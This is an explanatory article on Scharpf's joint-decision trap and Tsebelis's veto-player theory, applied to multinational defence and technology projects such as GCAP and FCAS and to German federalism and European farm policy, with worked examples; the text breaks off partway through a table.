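# Joint-decision traps and veto players in multinational technology projects

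## What is a pooled technology project, and who has to agree to its decisions?

In a pooled technology project, several governments jointly pay for and direct the work of building or running one technology, such as a fighter aircraft, a satellite system, a computing centre or an artificial intelligence model. The member governments usually keep a right to block the main decisions, so the work goes ahead only on terms that all or nearly all of them accept. Much of the evidence about how shared control works comes from the weapons programmes on which European states have cooperated since the 1950s.

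Two theories from political science address the effects of such blocking rights. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf compared his country's federal system with the European Community. He described a system in which member governments must all agree, results are poor, and the requirement to agree blocks its own reform. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis starts with the people and bodies whose agreement any change needs, whom he calls veto players, and examines how far apart their preferences are. Both theories bear on the puzzle that states pool resources to gain a capacity they lack alone, yet keep blocking rights that may waste it.

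### Why governments pool

A government that needs an expensive new weapon can develop it at home, buy a finished product abroad or develop it with partners. Koenig and Schütte compare the trade-offs in *Spending Together*, a chapter for the Munich Security Conference. Developing it at home keeps control and jobs in the country but may be too expensive. Buying abroad is usually fastest but makes the government dependent on the seller. Cooperation spreads the cost and gives the partners' forces compatible equipment, but it tends to be slow because the partners have different strategies and see different threats.

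Baudouin Heuninckx, a Belgian procurement official and legal scholar, concluded in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* (2008) that cooperation is the only way most European states can both afford the most expensive systems, such as fighter aircraft, and influence their design.

He also reports a rule of thumb that developing something jointly costs about as much as a national programme multiplied by the square root of the number of partners. If one country would spend €10 billion alone, two partners would spend about €14.1 billion in total, or €7.1 billion each. Four would spend €20 billion, or €5 billion each. Every partner saves money, but the group pays more than one country would for the same development work. The rule comes from research in 1980 and gives a rough estimate at best.

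Longer production runs bring a further saving. In a study of the French defence industry that Heuninckx cites, a 1 per cent rise in quantity raised total production cost by only 0.86 per cent. Two countries that order equal numbers together would therefore pay about 9 per cent less per unit, and three about 14 per cent less. Critics of joint programmes expect much smaller savings. One put the saving on development at about 5 per cent, after counting the expense of keeping old equipment in service while the new system is late.

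Governments have motives besides money. Armed forces that use the same equipment can operate together more easily, and joint work can tie allies closer. Governments also want contracts and technology for their own firms. Some value the arrangement because it is hard to cancel. A finance ministry can quietly end a national programme, but partners in a joint programme put pressure on a government that wants to cut its order or leave. Even so, governments cooperate less than they say they intend to. EU members set a target for 35 per cent of their defence equipment spending to be collaborative, but Koenig and Schütte put the share at 18 per cent in 2021.

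### The layers of a project

A pooled project usually has four layers. The top layer is an agreement between governments, either a treaty or a memorandum of understanding (which most lawyers regard as not legally binding). The agreement sets the aims, the phases, each member's share of the cost and the rules for dividing the work. The next layer is a council of states, in which ministers or their delegates take the main decisions. An agency carries these out and manages the contracts. The contractors form the last layer, often as a consortium whose member companies are both its shareholders and its subcontractors.

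Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom set up such a structure for their joint fighter in December 2023. The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives each country an equal number of representatives on a steering committee. The committee elects the chief executive of the agency that negotiates and signs contracts with industry. The Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation (OCCAR), a European body that manages several weapons programmes, has a similar design. The *Convention on the Establishment of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation*, published by the UK government in 2007, places members' defence ministers or their delegates on a board of supervisors, and only the states taking part in a programme decide on it.

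The agency may be weaker than such an organisation chart suggests. In his later survey, *Collaborative Programs*, Heuninckx observed that governments often negotiate the main contract themselves and hand it to the agency to sign. He found national administrations unwilling to delegate much, and noted that companies in a consortium, some of them competitors, can find it as hard to agree as the states do.

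### The decisions that need consent

Suppose four governments want to build an aircraft together. Before they can launch the project, their military staffs must agree on what the aircraft should do, and their ministers must agree on who pays. All four must also find the money at about the same time. An election or a budget squeeze in one country can delay the other three for reasons unrelated to the aircraft. Heuninckx counts this need for simultaneous consent among the main causes of delay before launch.

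Governments have to negotiate the specification, because each air force has its own requirements and delivery date. They also have to negotiate the division of work. Many insist on *juste retour*, or fair return, under which a country's work share, the part of the contracts that goes to its firms, matches its payment. A government that pays 30 per cent of the cost then expects about 30 per cent of the work. Governments often settle development and production in separate agreements, and they may change the number of aircraft they want in between. Each change reopens negotiations over the division of work.

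Member countries must also agree on sites and senior posts. The fighter treaty, known as the GCAP convention, places the headquarters in the United Kingdom and requires that the chief executive and the directors come from different member countries, with a balance between those countries. A site or a post can serve as a side payment, which is anything of value that a player receives in return for consent.

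Members have to keep agreeing once work is under way. The three-nation fighter's agency submits a budget to the steering committee every year, and each phase of the programme needs approval. The treaty leaves the committee's voting procedure on such matters to a further arrangement between the governments, but it does set rules for larger changes. Amendments need unanimous consent and then ratification or acceptance by every member. Admitting a new member takes one unanimous decision before the agency may open negotiations and another before the newcomer may join.

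Exports often cause trouble, because one partner may want to sell to a country that another would be embarrassed to supply. The three governments have promised to support one another's exports as far as their laws and national security allow, and to hold high-level consultations if one of them has concerns. The treaty contains no express veto over exports, but it also provides no way to overrule a partner that objects. Germany's early reluctance to let other states pass German-made Leopard tanks to Ukraine illustrates the problem. Koenig and Schütte warned that a German demand for a veto over later exports could deter states from future joint projects.

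The members of the GCAP convention can dissolve their organisation only by unanimous written consent, so a government that has lost interest may leave but cannot end the project for the others. Members must settle disputes over the treaty's meaning by consultation, and no court or arbitrator can decide for them.

### Parliaments as a further veto

A minister who agrees to something in the council may still need a parliament to release the money. Germany is an unusually clear example. Its defence ministry submits every procurement contract above €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and can sign the contract once the committee approves it, according to the ministry's *Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*. The rule applies to small items as well as large ones, and a 2025 committee agenda, the Bundestag's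 *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung*, has a separate entry for pistol holsters.

In June 2021 the committee had to vote on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project of France, Germany and Spain that included a new fighter. France and Spain had no seat on the committee, although their aircraft depended on its vote. The committee approved the money despite scepticism in the defence ministry. This allowed research and development to go ahead between 2021 and 2027, at a cost to Germany of almost €4.5 billion, according to The National's *Germany approves next phase of France and Spain fighter jet plan*. The committee also attached conditions, which SLDinfo, a defence website, interpreted as showing a determination to keep close political control.

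It is harder to judge how much such a veto matters than whether it exists. Chomsky reports in *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects* that the committee approved 103 proposals worth nearly €83 billion in 2025, but that count does not show how many proposals the ministry changed or held back beforehand. Scharpf similarly argued that in German joint programmes, parliaments can accept or reject what governments have negotiated but rarely control the talks, except where negotiators anticipate their reaction. If a parliament wants exactly what its minister wants, its approval adds a step but otherwise has little effect.

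Parliaments also have a say when a project depends on a treaty. The fighter treaty could enter into force only after all three countries had ratified or accepted it, and the British government had to wait until parliamentary scrutiny ended on 16 April 2024 before ratifying, according to the UK Parliament's record.

### Voting rules, vetoes and the lack of agreement

An invented example illustrates the basic terms. Five governments jointly run a supercomputer and pay 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of its cost.

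| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member must consent. | Four governments want to buy newer chips, the fifth refuses, and the purchase fails. |
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes decide. | With one vote each, three governments appoint a director against the wishes of two. |
| Qualified majority | The rule demands a share of votes above one half but below unanimity. | If a purchase needs four votes out of five, one government cannot stop it but two together can. |
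| Weighted voting | Members cast different numbers of votes, often according to population or payment. | The government that pays 40 per cent of the cost casts 40 votes out of 100. |
| Formal veto | A written rule gives a player the power to block. | The founding treaty lets the host country refuse any new member. |
| De facto veto | A player can block although no rule says so, and the others must respect this in practice. | The only firm able to build the cooling system rejects the contract, and the governments rewrite it. |
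| Default outcome | This is what happens if the members reach no agreement. | Talks on next year's budget fail, and last year's budget continues. |
| Exit | A member leaves, at a cost that may rise as spending mounts. | One government gives notice and gives up its share of a machine that it helped to pay for. |

A single member can still have a veto under a majority rule. If the five governments weighted their votes by payment and required 65 votes out of 100, the largest payer, with 40 votes, could block any decision alone because the other four have only 60. OCCAR has a rule with this effect for some important decisions. Under the UK government's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors modifying Annex IV to the Convention* (2025), ten opposing votes are enough to block these decisions, and each founding state started with ten.

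Members may also act as if they need unanimity when the law requires less. Scharpf found that ministries in the German federal government and the states (*Länder*) sought near-unanimous agreement even where a majority could legally have decided.

Companies can also hold a de facto veto. In June 2026 Germany and France dropped their joint fighter (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*), which Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had both publicly backed. A German official explained in Daily Sabah's *France, Germany scrap joint fighter jet project amid industry dispute* that the two leaders had concluded that the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, would not agree on a joint aircraft. This is one government's account, and politicians have reason to blame the firms, but it fits public statements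 by Dassault's head that the company could build the fighter alone and did not want the project "co-managed". The official said that other parts of FCAS would continue, including the network meant to link aircraft and drones.

The result of failing to agree often changes once a project has begun. Before launch, each government remains free to go its own way, so a veto protects it from being drawn into a bad bargain. After launch, as Scharpf pointed out, the existing joint policy usually stays in place, even if circumstances have changed and most members would now prefer something else. A government that vetoes changes at that stage can hold its partners to a bad bargain.

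How tightly a pooled project binds its members depends on the terms for leaving. A government that wants to leave the GCAP convention must first consult its partners and then give written notice, which normally takes effect after 12 months. It must meet its commitments up to that date. Outstanding costs, legal claims and duties of secrecy continue to bind it afterwards, unless all the parties agree otherwise.

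## How does the joint-decision trap work?

Scharpf developed his theory to explain why the European Community had neither advanced as its supporters hoped nor fallen apart as sceptics expected. Three decades after its founding, governments complained constantly about its policies but stayed, and new members kept joining. He had seen the same frustration and permanence in West Germany, where constitutional reforms in 1969 had made the federal government and the eleven Länder jointly responsible for fields such as university building, regional industrial policy and farm modernisation. He traced both cases to similar decision rules.

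### The two conditions

The trap arises when central decisions depend directly on the consent of member governments and this consent has to be unanimous or nearly so.

In the United States, federal decisions do not depend directly on the agreement of state governments, because voters elect the president and both houses of Congress. In Germany, the Länder governments sit in the upper house, the Bundesrat, and most important federal laws need its approval. In the European Community, national ministers took the main decisions in the Council. Scharpf expected governments in this position to protect their own powers and administrative routines as well as their voters' interests. American senators have less reason to protect their state government's powers, because they answer to voters rather than to that government.

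German ministries had good reason to seek near-unanimity even where the law did not require it. A government that wins one majority vote may lose a later one, so a cautious government would rather keep its veto. Länder that stood to gain from a federal proposal therefore refused to vote for it until nearly all the others agreed. This kept the federal government from playing some Länder off against the rest. Scharpf thought the habit might not develop in a very large group, where unanimous agreement takes too much effort, or where the central government could make a separate deal with each member.

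### Why unanimity protects an outdated policy

Economists had made a strong case for unanimity. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock asked which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the later votes would be about. Any rule short of unanimity lets some members make decisions that harm those they outvote. Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* gives the example of several owners who drill into one oil pool. Each owner's drilling harms the others, so they may all want a common limit. But if a majority sets the quotas, an owner with unusually modern equipment may end up with a limit that suits the others better. Under unanimity, that owner can refuse until the terms are acceptable. The group can still adopt a change that hurts some members if the winners pay them enough to gain their consent, and a change that would not gain the winners enough to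 do so is not worth making.

Buchanan and Tullock kept unanimity as the ideal but accepted majority rule as a practical expedient for some decisions. Members who know that their consent is indispensable hide what they want so that they can get more in exchange for it, and this haggling takes more time and effort as the group grows. Majority rule reduces the haggling because the others can replace a stubborn member of the majority with someone outside it.

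Scharpf doubted that bargaining costs mattered much among a few governments whose interests were fairly clear. He objected to unanimity because of the default outcome, meaning what happens when members fail to agree, whose importance the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had recently pointed out. The case for unanimity depends on members remaining free to act separately if they fail to agree. They are free to do so when they set up a joint system, which is why the founding agreement usually benefits all of them. But once the system is running and members cannot easily leave, a single member can keep the old policy in force by withholding its consent.

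In an invented example, governments A, B and C run a joint policy that suited all of them when they adopted it. Circumstances have changed, and the policy is now worth 2 units a year to A, 2 to B and 8 to C, or 12 in total. A new policy would be worth 9 to A, 9 to B and 6 to C, or 24 in total. If the old policy lapsed when the three failed to agree, and none of them could achieve anything alone, they would all accept the new one. But the old policy continues when they fail to agree, so C has good reason to refuse a change that would lose it 2 units a year.

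Buchanan and Tullock would have A and B compensate C. A and B would gain 7 units each, so they could easily cover C's loss of 2. But C can hold out for anything up to 14, and the three may haggle over the amount for a long time. Scharpf added that side payments often cannot make up for a loss at all. Governments find it hard to put a price on sovereignty or on established ways of working. They may also know exactly what they would lose from a proposal while its benefits remain vague. In a recession, when everybody stands to lose something, each government may fight to avoid its own loss and overlook a larger loss to the group. The economists and Scharpf therefore disagree mainly about how often side payments can work.

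Joint systems have a further weakness if members have given up the right to act alone. A common market, for example, works only if governments stop making conflicting rules. If they then fail to agree on a joint rule, they may have no way to deal with an urgent problem. Scharpf thought that such a group could be less capable than a smaller state with fewer resources but the freedom to use them.

### Confrontation, bargaining and problem-solving

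Groups that require unanimity can still avoid poor results, depending largely on how their members deal with one another. Scharpf distinguished three styles. In confrontation, members use power to try to impose their will. In bargaining, each member pursues its own gain and accepts only a deal that leaves it at least as well off as no deal. In problem-solving, members set their own gain aside and look for the best way to reach a common goal. They may do so because they care about the goal, or because they have separately settled who pays and who benefits.

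When a decision must be unanimous, confrontation rarely helps supporters of a change, because they need their opponents' consent. German education ministers learned this in the 1970s, when the federal government took sides in a fierce dispute over schools. The first drafts of a national education plan were remarkably progressive, but the plan needed the consent of nine of the eleven Länder premiers and did not get it. Negotiators repeatedly weakened the plan while public enthusiasm and money ran out. They gave up in 1982 without securing even the expansion of education that both progressives and conservatives wanted.

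Confrontation works better for a member that wants to keep things as they are or can credibly threaten to leave. Scharpf credited Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher with using such threats to win significant changes in Community policy.

Problem-solving can produce results that bargaining does not. A government may accept a loss that nobody can compensate immediately, because it trusts the others to do the same when their turn comes. This trust is hard to build and easy to lose. Suppose one partner in a joint aircraft project sincerely believes that a lighter design would be better. The others may suspect it of trying to help its own industry and retaliate by blocking something it wants. The partner then becomes suspicious too, and the next technical disagreement is harder to settle. Bargaining requires much less trust, so governments can fall back on it when problem-solving fails. Scharpf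 suspected that joint systems would tend to settle into bargaining.

The trap leads to poor decisions because governments negotiate what to do and how to divide the costs and benefits at the same time. A government that thinks its share is unfair can veto a good design until the others offer it more money or work. Every substantive choice then prompts further demands, and no member will accept less than it already has. Scharpf blamed the poor results in Germany and the European Community on the combination of unanimity and bargaining.

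Scharpf knew that some small European states governed themselves well by near-unanimous agreement, which he linked to a shared sense of vulnerability. Austria and Finland, for instance, remembered violent internal conflict. Steady economic growth also helps, because everyone can gain at the same time. Blom-Hansen (1999) later argued in *Avoiding the 'joint-decision trap'* that such traps may be more common than Scharpf thought, but that joint decision-making does not inevitably lead to them.

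### Two rules for dividing money

Scharpf found that governments in the German joint programmes used two rules to divide money when they could not agree on who deserved more. Usually, all the Länder benefited equally under a simple formula, such as a fixed amount per inhabitant or, for road building, per registered car. If they could not maintain equality, a Land whose percentage of the money fell still had to receive at least as much in absolute terms as before.

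Simple formulas prevent many quarrels, but they largely ignore need. The fallback rule also makes it expensive to redirect money. Suppose three regions receive €50 million, €30 million and €20 million from a joint fund, and the third falls into a slump. To double that region's share to 40 per cent without cutting the others' funding, the governments would have to increase the fund from €100 million to about €133 million.

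Something similar happened in regional industrial policy, which had seemed the most rational of the German programmes. The governments had agreed on economic criteria and used statistical models to choose the areas that would receive subsidies. Most of these areas lay along the eastern border or had little industry. The recession after 1974 hit old industrial regions that had been too prosperous to qualify. Unemployment in those regions rose far above that in many subsidised rural areas, but the governments could not agree to move the subsidies there.

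The federal government instead funded a temporary extra programme for regions that depended on the car industry. It later added others for the Saar, for steel regions generally and for Bremen. The old subsidies continued alongside the new ones, and regions again used public money to compete for firms, which the original programme was supposed to prevent.

Farm investment funding was similarly rigid. The agriculture ministers set up a planning group, which found that the money favoured the large farms of northern Germany over the small farms and hill regions of the south, with little regard to need. The ministers still could not agree to redistribute it.

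The Community began with a less equal arrangement, in which members accepted that West Germany should pay more and receive less because German industry gained most from the common market. When the same rules made the United Kingdom a large contributor, the British considered them unfair, but the members could not agree on a new principle. They made limited adjustments in 1984, after Britain had threatened to leave and the farm policy was close to bankruptcy. Scharpf concluded that unequal rules are especially hard to revise because there is no obvious, simple alternative that everyone might accept. The fair-return rule in arms projects, which ties a country's share of the work to its share of the cost, is the kind of simple rule he would expect from governments that distrust one another.

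### Why shared financing encourages overspending

Shared financing gives politicians a reason to spend more than any of them would spend alone. Suppose a hospital costs €100 million and is worth as much to each government, in votes and goodwill, as €60 million of other spending. Neither the federal government nor a Land would build it alone. If they split the bill, each pays €50 million and can still claim full credit, so both approve it. Scharpf reported from interviews that German officials understood this well. Interest groups, politicians and civil servants in a field might disagree about everything else, but they united to keep its status as a joint programme.

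The joint programme for hospital building also gave hospitals a strong incentive to expand, because it repaid the full cost of investment and health insurers covered the running costs. The Länder received federal money in proportion to their population and did not want to forfeit their share, so they built even where hospital services were already adequate. This led to considerable excess capacity and growing deficits in the insurance system.

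According to figures that Scharpf cites, the joint programmes took 6.8 per cent of federal spending in 1970. Their share had grown to 9.5 per cent by 1974, and three years later it stood at 11.2 per cent. This growth fits the theory, especially because the programmes kept their money after 1975, when the government severely cut many others. However, the figures cannot separate the effect of shared financing from that of the strong public demand at the time for better universities and hospitals.

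The later figures also show a limit to the trap. The share fell to 8.2 per cent in 1980 and 7.4 per cent in 1983. The federal government had been unable to redirect the programmes, but it could put less money into them. The Länder offered little resistance because some rich ones had come to prefer acting alone and poor ones had gained less than they hoped. All had to contribute on the same terms, so some of the poorest could not afford to claim their full share during the recession. In 1984 the governments took hospital finance out of the joint system altogether.

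The overspending argument applies less directly to a project between nations. In Germany, two levels of government can claim credit from the same voters for one hospital, whereas governments that share a fighter aircraft answer to different voters, and the benefits to each country may be separate. Farm policy is a closer comparison because the partners were nation states.

### What happened in European farm policy

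The Common Agricultural Policy began as a bargain between France and West Germany. France had productive farms and low food prices, and wanted to sell to its neighbours. Germany had higher prices and wanted to protect its farmers from French competition. To satisfy both, the governments opened the market, which ruled out general limits on production, and guaranteed prices close to the high German level. A Community fund had to buy whatever farmers could not sell at those prices.

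Guaranteed prices led farmers to produce more than people would buy. The policy cost the Community more than 6 billion ECU (the European currency unit of the time) in 1976, almost 12 billion in 1980 and 16.5 billion in 1984. Consumers paid twice, through high food prices and through taxes. The policy also failed to give small farmers an adequate income, because the guaranteed prices mainly benefited large and productive farms.

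Agriculture ministers had little reason to object to the high prices, since the money came from the Community budget and not from their own. Finance ministers in countries that received more than they paid also had little reason to object. The two large net contributors, West Germany and the United Kingdom, had more reason. Germany accepted the cost partly because its industry profited from the common market and partly because it had asked for the high prices itself.

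Scharpf acknowledged that this original German support had nothing to do with the decision rule. Farm policy is therefore weak evidence that unanimity produces bad policies, but better evidence that it keeps them in place. Governments had underestimated how fast the cost would grow, and by the time they understood this, any one of them could block a reform.

The governments acted only when the Community was running out of money. Raising its revenue required unanimous consent, so the net contributors also had a veto. In 1984 the governments introduced fairly generous production quotas for milk and reduced the border payments that had kept prices high in countries with strong currencies. The second change would have hurt German farmers, so the Community allowed Germany to compensate them with national subsidies. The members had eased their budget problem by giving up part of the common policy.

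### Why members keep their vetoes

Joint decision-making is a trap in a second way. Scharpf argued that members usually will not replace unanimity, despite its costs, because the governments that would have to agree to the change are the ones that would lose their vetoes.

The German federal government needed help from the Länder in the 1970s to fight unemployment and inflation. The Länder offered compromises on policy and asked in return for more money or more control over how the federal government used its powers. They never refused outright, because an open blockade might have turned the public against the Bundesrat's veto. The federal government was under pressure to create jobs and reluctant to start a constitutional fight that might paralyse everything else, so it accepted one deal after another. Its share of total tax revenue fell from 53 per cent in 1970 to 48 per cent in 1983, although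 its responsibilities did not shrink.

Community governments behaved similarly. Even those most reluctant about integration would rather accept a policy they disliked than weaken their control over future ones. The Single European Act of 1986 committed them to a market without internal borders by the end of 1992. It allowed qualified-majority voting on many routine matters but kept unanimity for a long list of more important decisions and for changes to the treaties. Later treaties extended majority voting to many more fields, so Scharpf was too pessimistic in expecting the new voting rules to make little practical difference. Treaty changes still require every member's consent.

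Under Scharpf's formal definition, a joint-decision trap must have a built-in tendency to produce worse results than a single government of similar size and resources could achieve. It must also be a "local optimum" for everybody with the power to change it, meaning that each prefers it to any small reform on offer. Members may know that a complete overhaul would benefit them in the long run, but it would leave many of them worse off at first. Scharpf thought escape was possible if an outside shock or a dramatic decline in performance made the existing arrangement unattractive even to those who had defended it. He limited the theory to continuing associations that members cannot easily leave.

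Germany tried to escape the trap in 2003 and 2004. Scharpf (2005), in *No Exit from the Joint Decision Trap?*, described a constitutional commission on which he had served as an expert. The commission was meant to reduce the Bundesrat's vetoes and, in return, give the Länder wider powers to legislate. Reform needed a two-thirds majority in both houses. Before the work began, a coalition of East German and small West German Länder had kept the most divisive subjects off the agenda, including their boundaries, their own powers to tax and the payments from rich Länder to poor ones.

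The Länder were willing to give up their veto over federal laws that regulated how they organised their administration. In return, they demanded a new veto over any federal law that imposed significant costs on them. Scharpf doubted that this exchange would have reduced the number of vetoes. The commission settled about 80 per cent of the issues before it, but the talks collapsed after a year, chiefly over education.

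The commission's procedure contributed to the failure. Its members had promised to look for the best solution rather than trade concessions, and they divided the subjects among small working groups. Within a single subject, often only one side had anything to gain. The two sides might have exchanged a concession on education for one on policing, but no group dealt with both. Scharpf also found that negotiators were arguing about different questions. Officials from the Länder wanted to discuss who should hold a power, while federal specialists defended the present policy. The two chairs began to assemble a package across subjects with less than six weeks left. Bargaining, despite its faults, might have worked better than a half-hearted attempt at problem-solving.

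Party politics made the deadlock worse, because opposition parties often control enough Länder to block federal laws and may do so simply to make the government look weak before an election. A multinational project has no common election for an opposition to win, so the German experience may overstate this difficulty. The deadlock ended after the two largest parties formed a coalition. In 2006 they passed a reform that narrowed the old veto over administrative rules and, much as the earlier commission had planned, created a new one over certain costly laws.

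### How a central proposer reduces the work

In 1988 Scharpf set aside the cost of reaching agreement because so few governments took part. He gave it more weight in *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited* (2006), when the European Union had 25 members. He now argued that a central proposer, in this case the European Commission, made agreement much easier to find.

Suppose that N governments negotiate directly with one another and each has *a* concerns, such as the cost of a project or the jobs at a particular factory. Each government has to compare every one of its concerns with every concern of each partner. That makes *a* × *a* checks for each of its N − 1 partners, and for all the governments together:

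N(N − 1)*a*²

If a central proposer drafts a single text, each government needs to compare only that text with its own *a* concerns, so the total falls to N*a*.

If each government has five concerns, four governments would need 300 checks without a proposer and 20 with one. Twenty-seven governments would need 17,550 and 135. The proposer therefore cuts the work by a factor of 15 in the small group and 130 in the large one. These figures are only an illustration, since real governments do not examine every combination and a rejected draft means another round. But they show why a large group can hardly negotiate unless somebody prepares a common text. The agency of a pooled technology project could prepare that text if the governments were willing to let it.

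The Union could also act without governments' consent in some important fields, where, as Scharpf had noted a year earlier, the Commission, the Court of Justice and the European Central Bank could impose decisions. Where governments still had to agree, he softened his pessimism only slightly. A skilled proposer can find a deal that suits everyone and save them months of negotiation, but cannot overrule a government that prefers the existing policy. In the example of the three governments, a proposer could draft the new policy and suggest a fair payment to C. But if C valued its present position more than anything A and B could offer, the old policy would stay in force.

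## How does veto-player theory predict what a group can agree on?

Scharpf explained how one government can keep an outdated policy in force, but he did not offer a general method for working out which changes all the governments would accept. George Tsebelis, then a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed such a method. He places the existing policy and each player's preferred policy on a line or a map and looks for alternatives that every player with a veto prefers to the existing policy.

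### Veto players and the winset

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, distinguishes individual veto players from collective ones. The US president is an individual veto player, although Congress can override a veto with two-thirds majorities. The House of Representatives is a collective veto player. A bill needs the House's consent, but the House decides by majority vote, so no single member's consent is required.

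In a pooled technology project that requires unanimity, each government is a separate veto player. If the governments switch to majority voting with equal votes, no single government has a veto, and their council becomes one collective veto player. In the Single European Act, European governments made this kind of change for many decisions.

The number of veto players can differ from the number of bodies whose consent a constitution or treaty requires. Tsebelis starts by counting those bodies. If the same parties always make up the majority in one of them, he counts the parties instead, because each can withhold votes that the others need. A defence minister who needs money from a parliament run by a three-party coalition may therefore face three veto players there. Finally, he drops any player whose preferences make its veto redundant.

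Tsebelis gives each player an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it could decide alone. The player prefers whichever of two policies is closer to that point. The winset of the status quo is the set of policies that could replace it because enough players prefer them. Under unanimity, every veto player must prefer the new policy to the existing one.

The unanimity core is the set of policies that the group cannot change without making at least one veto player worse off. If players disagree only about size, the core runs from the smallest ideal size to the largest. An existing policy inside the core stays in place because its winset, the set of alternatives that every veto player would accept over it, is empty.

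Tsebelis uses the term policy stability for the difficulty of making significant changes. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) measures it by the size of the winset, the set of proposals that could succeed. If the winset is large, some of these proposals are likely to meet external limits such as a budget. If it is small, the players can agree only on minor changes, which may not be worth the trouble of negotiating.

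### Choosing the size of a shared facility

Suppose three states want to build a research facility together. They have none now, so the status quo is a size of 0. The cautious state's ideal size is 4, the middle state's is 6 and the ambitious state's is 10. Each state prefers whichever size is closer to its ideal, whether that size is too large or too small.

The cautious state will accept anything between 0 and 8. At exactly 8 the facility is 4 units too large for it, which is as bad as having no facility at all. In general, a state with an ideal size *i* will accept any size between the status quo *q* and:

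2*i* − *q*

The middle state will therefore accept anything up to 12, and the ambitious state anything up to 20. Under unanimity, the three can agree on any size between 0 and 8. If two votes out of three are enough, the range extends to 12, because the middle and ambitious states can outvote the cautious one.

Suppose a fourth state joins with an ideal size of 5 and a veto of its own. It will accept anything up to 10, so the range under unanimity is still 0 to 8. An extra veto player changes nothing if its position lies among those of the existing ones, which Tsebelis calls absorption. If the fourth state's ideal size were instead 1, it would reject anything above 2, and the range would shrink to between 0 and 2.

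Absorption also occurs when players disagree about several things at once, such as a facility's size and its opening hours. Tsebelis proves this by contradiction. Suppose a newcomer lies among the existing players, and they all prefer some new policy to the status quo but the newcomer does not. On a map of possible policies, a line through the midpoint between the two policies, at right angles to the line joining them, separates the players closer to the new policy from those closer to the status quo. The existing players must all be on the new policy's side and the newcomer on the other, so the newcomer cannot lie among them.

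A newcomer whose position lies outside the existing ones may still make no difference to a particular decision. A fourth state with an ideal size of 12 would leave the range at 0 to 8. But if the facility were already at size 11, the original three would all agree to cut it to 10, and the fourth would refuse.

### Number, distance and cohesion

Tsebelis predicts from this geometry that adding a veto player never widens the range of possible changes, because a newcomer can block options but cannot make the others accept anything they would have refused before. He also predicts that moving two players further apart along the same line does not widen the range and often narrows it.

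The number of partners alone is therefore a poor guide to what they can agree on. Ten states whose ideal sizes run from 4 to 10 can agree on the same range as the three states in the example. Two states that want sizes of 1 and 10 cannot agree on anything above 2.

Tsebelis expects a collective veto player that decides by simple majority to allow more change when its members are divided than when they are cohesive. Suppose that a parliament must approve both the size and the location of the facility. If its members all think alike, they will accept only what a single typical member would accept. If they are divided, reformers can put together a majority in several different ways, and some of these majorities may pass a plan that a member in the middle would dislike.

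He makes this precise with a circle called the yolk, which lies near the centre of the members' positions. To find it, one draws every line that splits the members so that neither side alone has a majority, and then the smallest circle that touches all of these lines. If *r* is the radius of the yolk and *d* is the distance from its centre to the status quo, every policy that a majority prefers to the status quo lies within this distance of the centre:

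*d* + 2*r*

If the status quo is 5 units from the centre of the yolk and the yolk has a radius of 0.5, a majority might accept a policy up to 6 units from that centre. If all members want the same policy, the radius is zero and the limit is 5 units.

A qualified majority requirement reverses the effect of cohesion. A council that needs two-thirds of the votes can change policy more when its members hold similar views, because reformers can more easily win the votes they need from members some way from the centre. A member that always votes no makes the requirement even stricter. If a council of six needs four votes and one government refuses everything, reformers must win four of the remaining five.

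In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) describes his conditions as sufficient but not necessary for stability. Many veto players who want very different things will rarely agree on a major change, unless the existing policy is so outdated that they all want to move in the same direction. Change is easier with few veto players but may still not happen. For example, a government that owns a facility alone can rebuild it whenever it likes, but it may be content with what it has.

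### Who makes the proposal

The three states can agree on any size between 0 and 8, and the result depends on the agenda setter, the player who chooses which proposal the others accept or reject. If the ambitious state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose a size just below 8, and the cautious state will accept because this is slightly better than nothing. If the cautious state makes the only offer, it will propose 4 and the other two will accept. The middle state would propose and get 6.

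People often say that groups that decide by unanimity settle on the lowest common denominator, which in this example could mean a facility of size 4 or one almost twice as large.

Who can make proposals also matters under majority voting. If two votes are enough and only the ambitious state can propose, it can get its full 10, since the middle state prefers that to no facility. If any state can propose amendments and the states keep voting, the result should be 6, the middle state's ideal. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, explains that when members vote repeatedly between pairs of options on a line, the middle member's ideal defeats every alternative.

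A proposer also has to know what the others will accept. Miller compares legislatures that foresee a president's veto with legislatures that pass the bill they like best. Similarly, if the ambitious state proposed a facility of size 10 without anticipating the cautious state's veto, nothing would be built, even though all three states would have preferred any size between 0 and 8 to no facility.

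Miller also considers a president who can make a credible threat before the legislature acts. If the cautious state could convince its partners that it would reject anything above 5, the ambitious state would offer 5. But the partners have reason to doubt that threat, because the cautious state would still prefer a facility of 7 to none.

Governments may also take turns making proposals. In *Veto games*, Chen and Ordeshook (1998) modelled this process with a veto for every player. They found an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would want to change alone) in which the first proposer offers a policy that everyone prefers to the status quo, and no other policy would be better for everyone. In the facility example, any size from 4 to just below 8 meets both conditions.

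Tsebelis points out that the advantage of proposing shrinks as stability grows. If a state with an ideal size of 1 also had a veto, it would propose 1, and even the ambitious state could get at most just under 2. When no change is possible, it does not matter who proposes.

### Why a group adjusts late

Suppose the ambitious state made the offer and the three built a facility of size 8, to use a round number. The status quo is now 8, so the facility stays that size if they fail to agree. The cautious and middle states want it smaller and the ambitious state wants it larger, so under unanimity nothing changes.

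Then demand grows. The table shows what the states can agree on if all three ideal sizes rise by the same amount.

| Situation | Ideal sizes | Existing size | Range under unanimity | Range with two votes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the facility exists | 4, 6, 10 | 0 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 12 |
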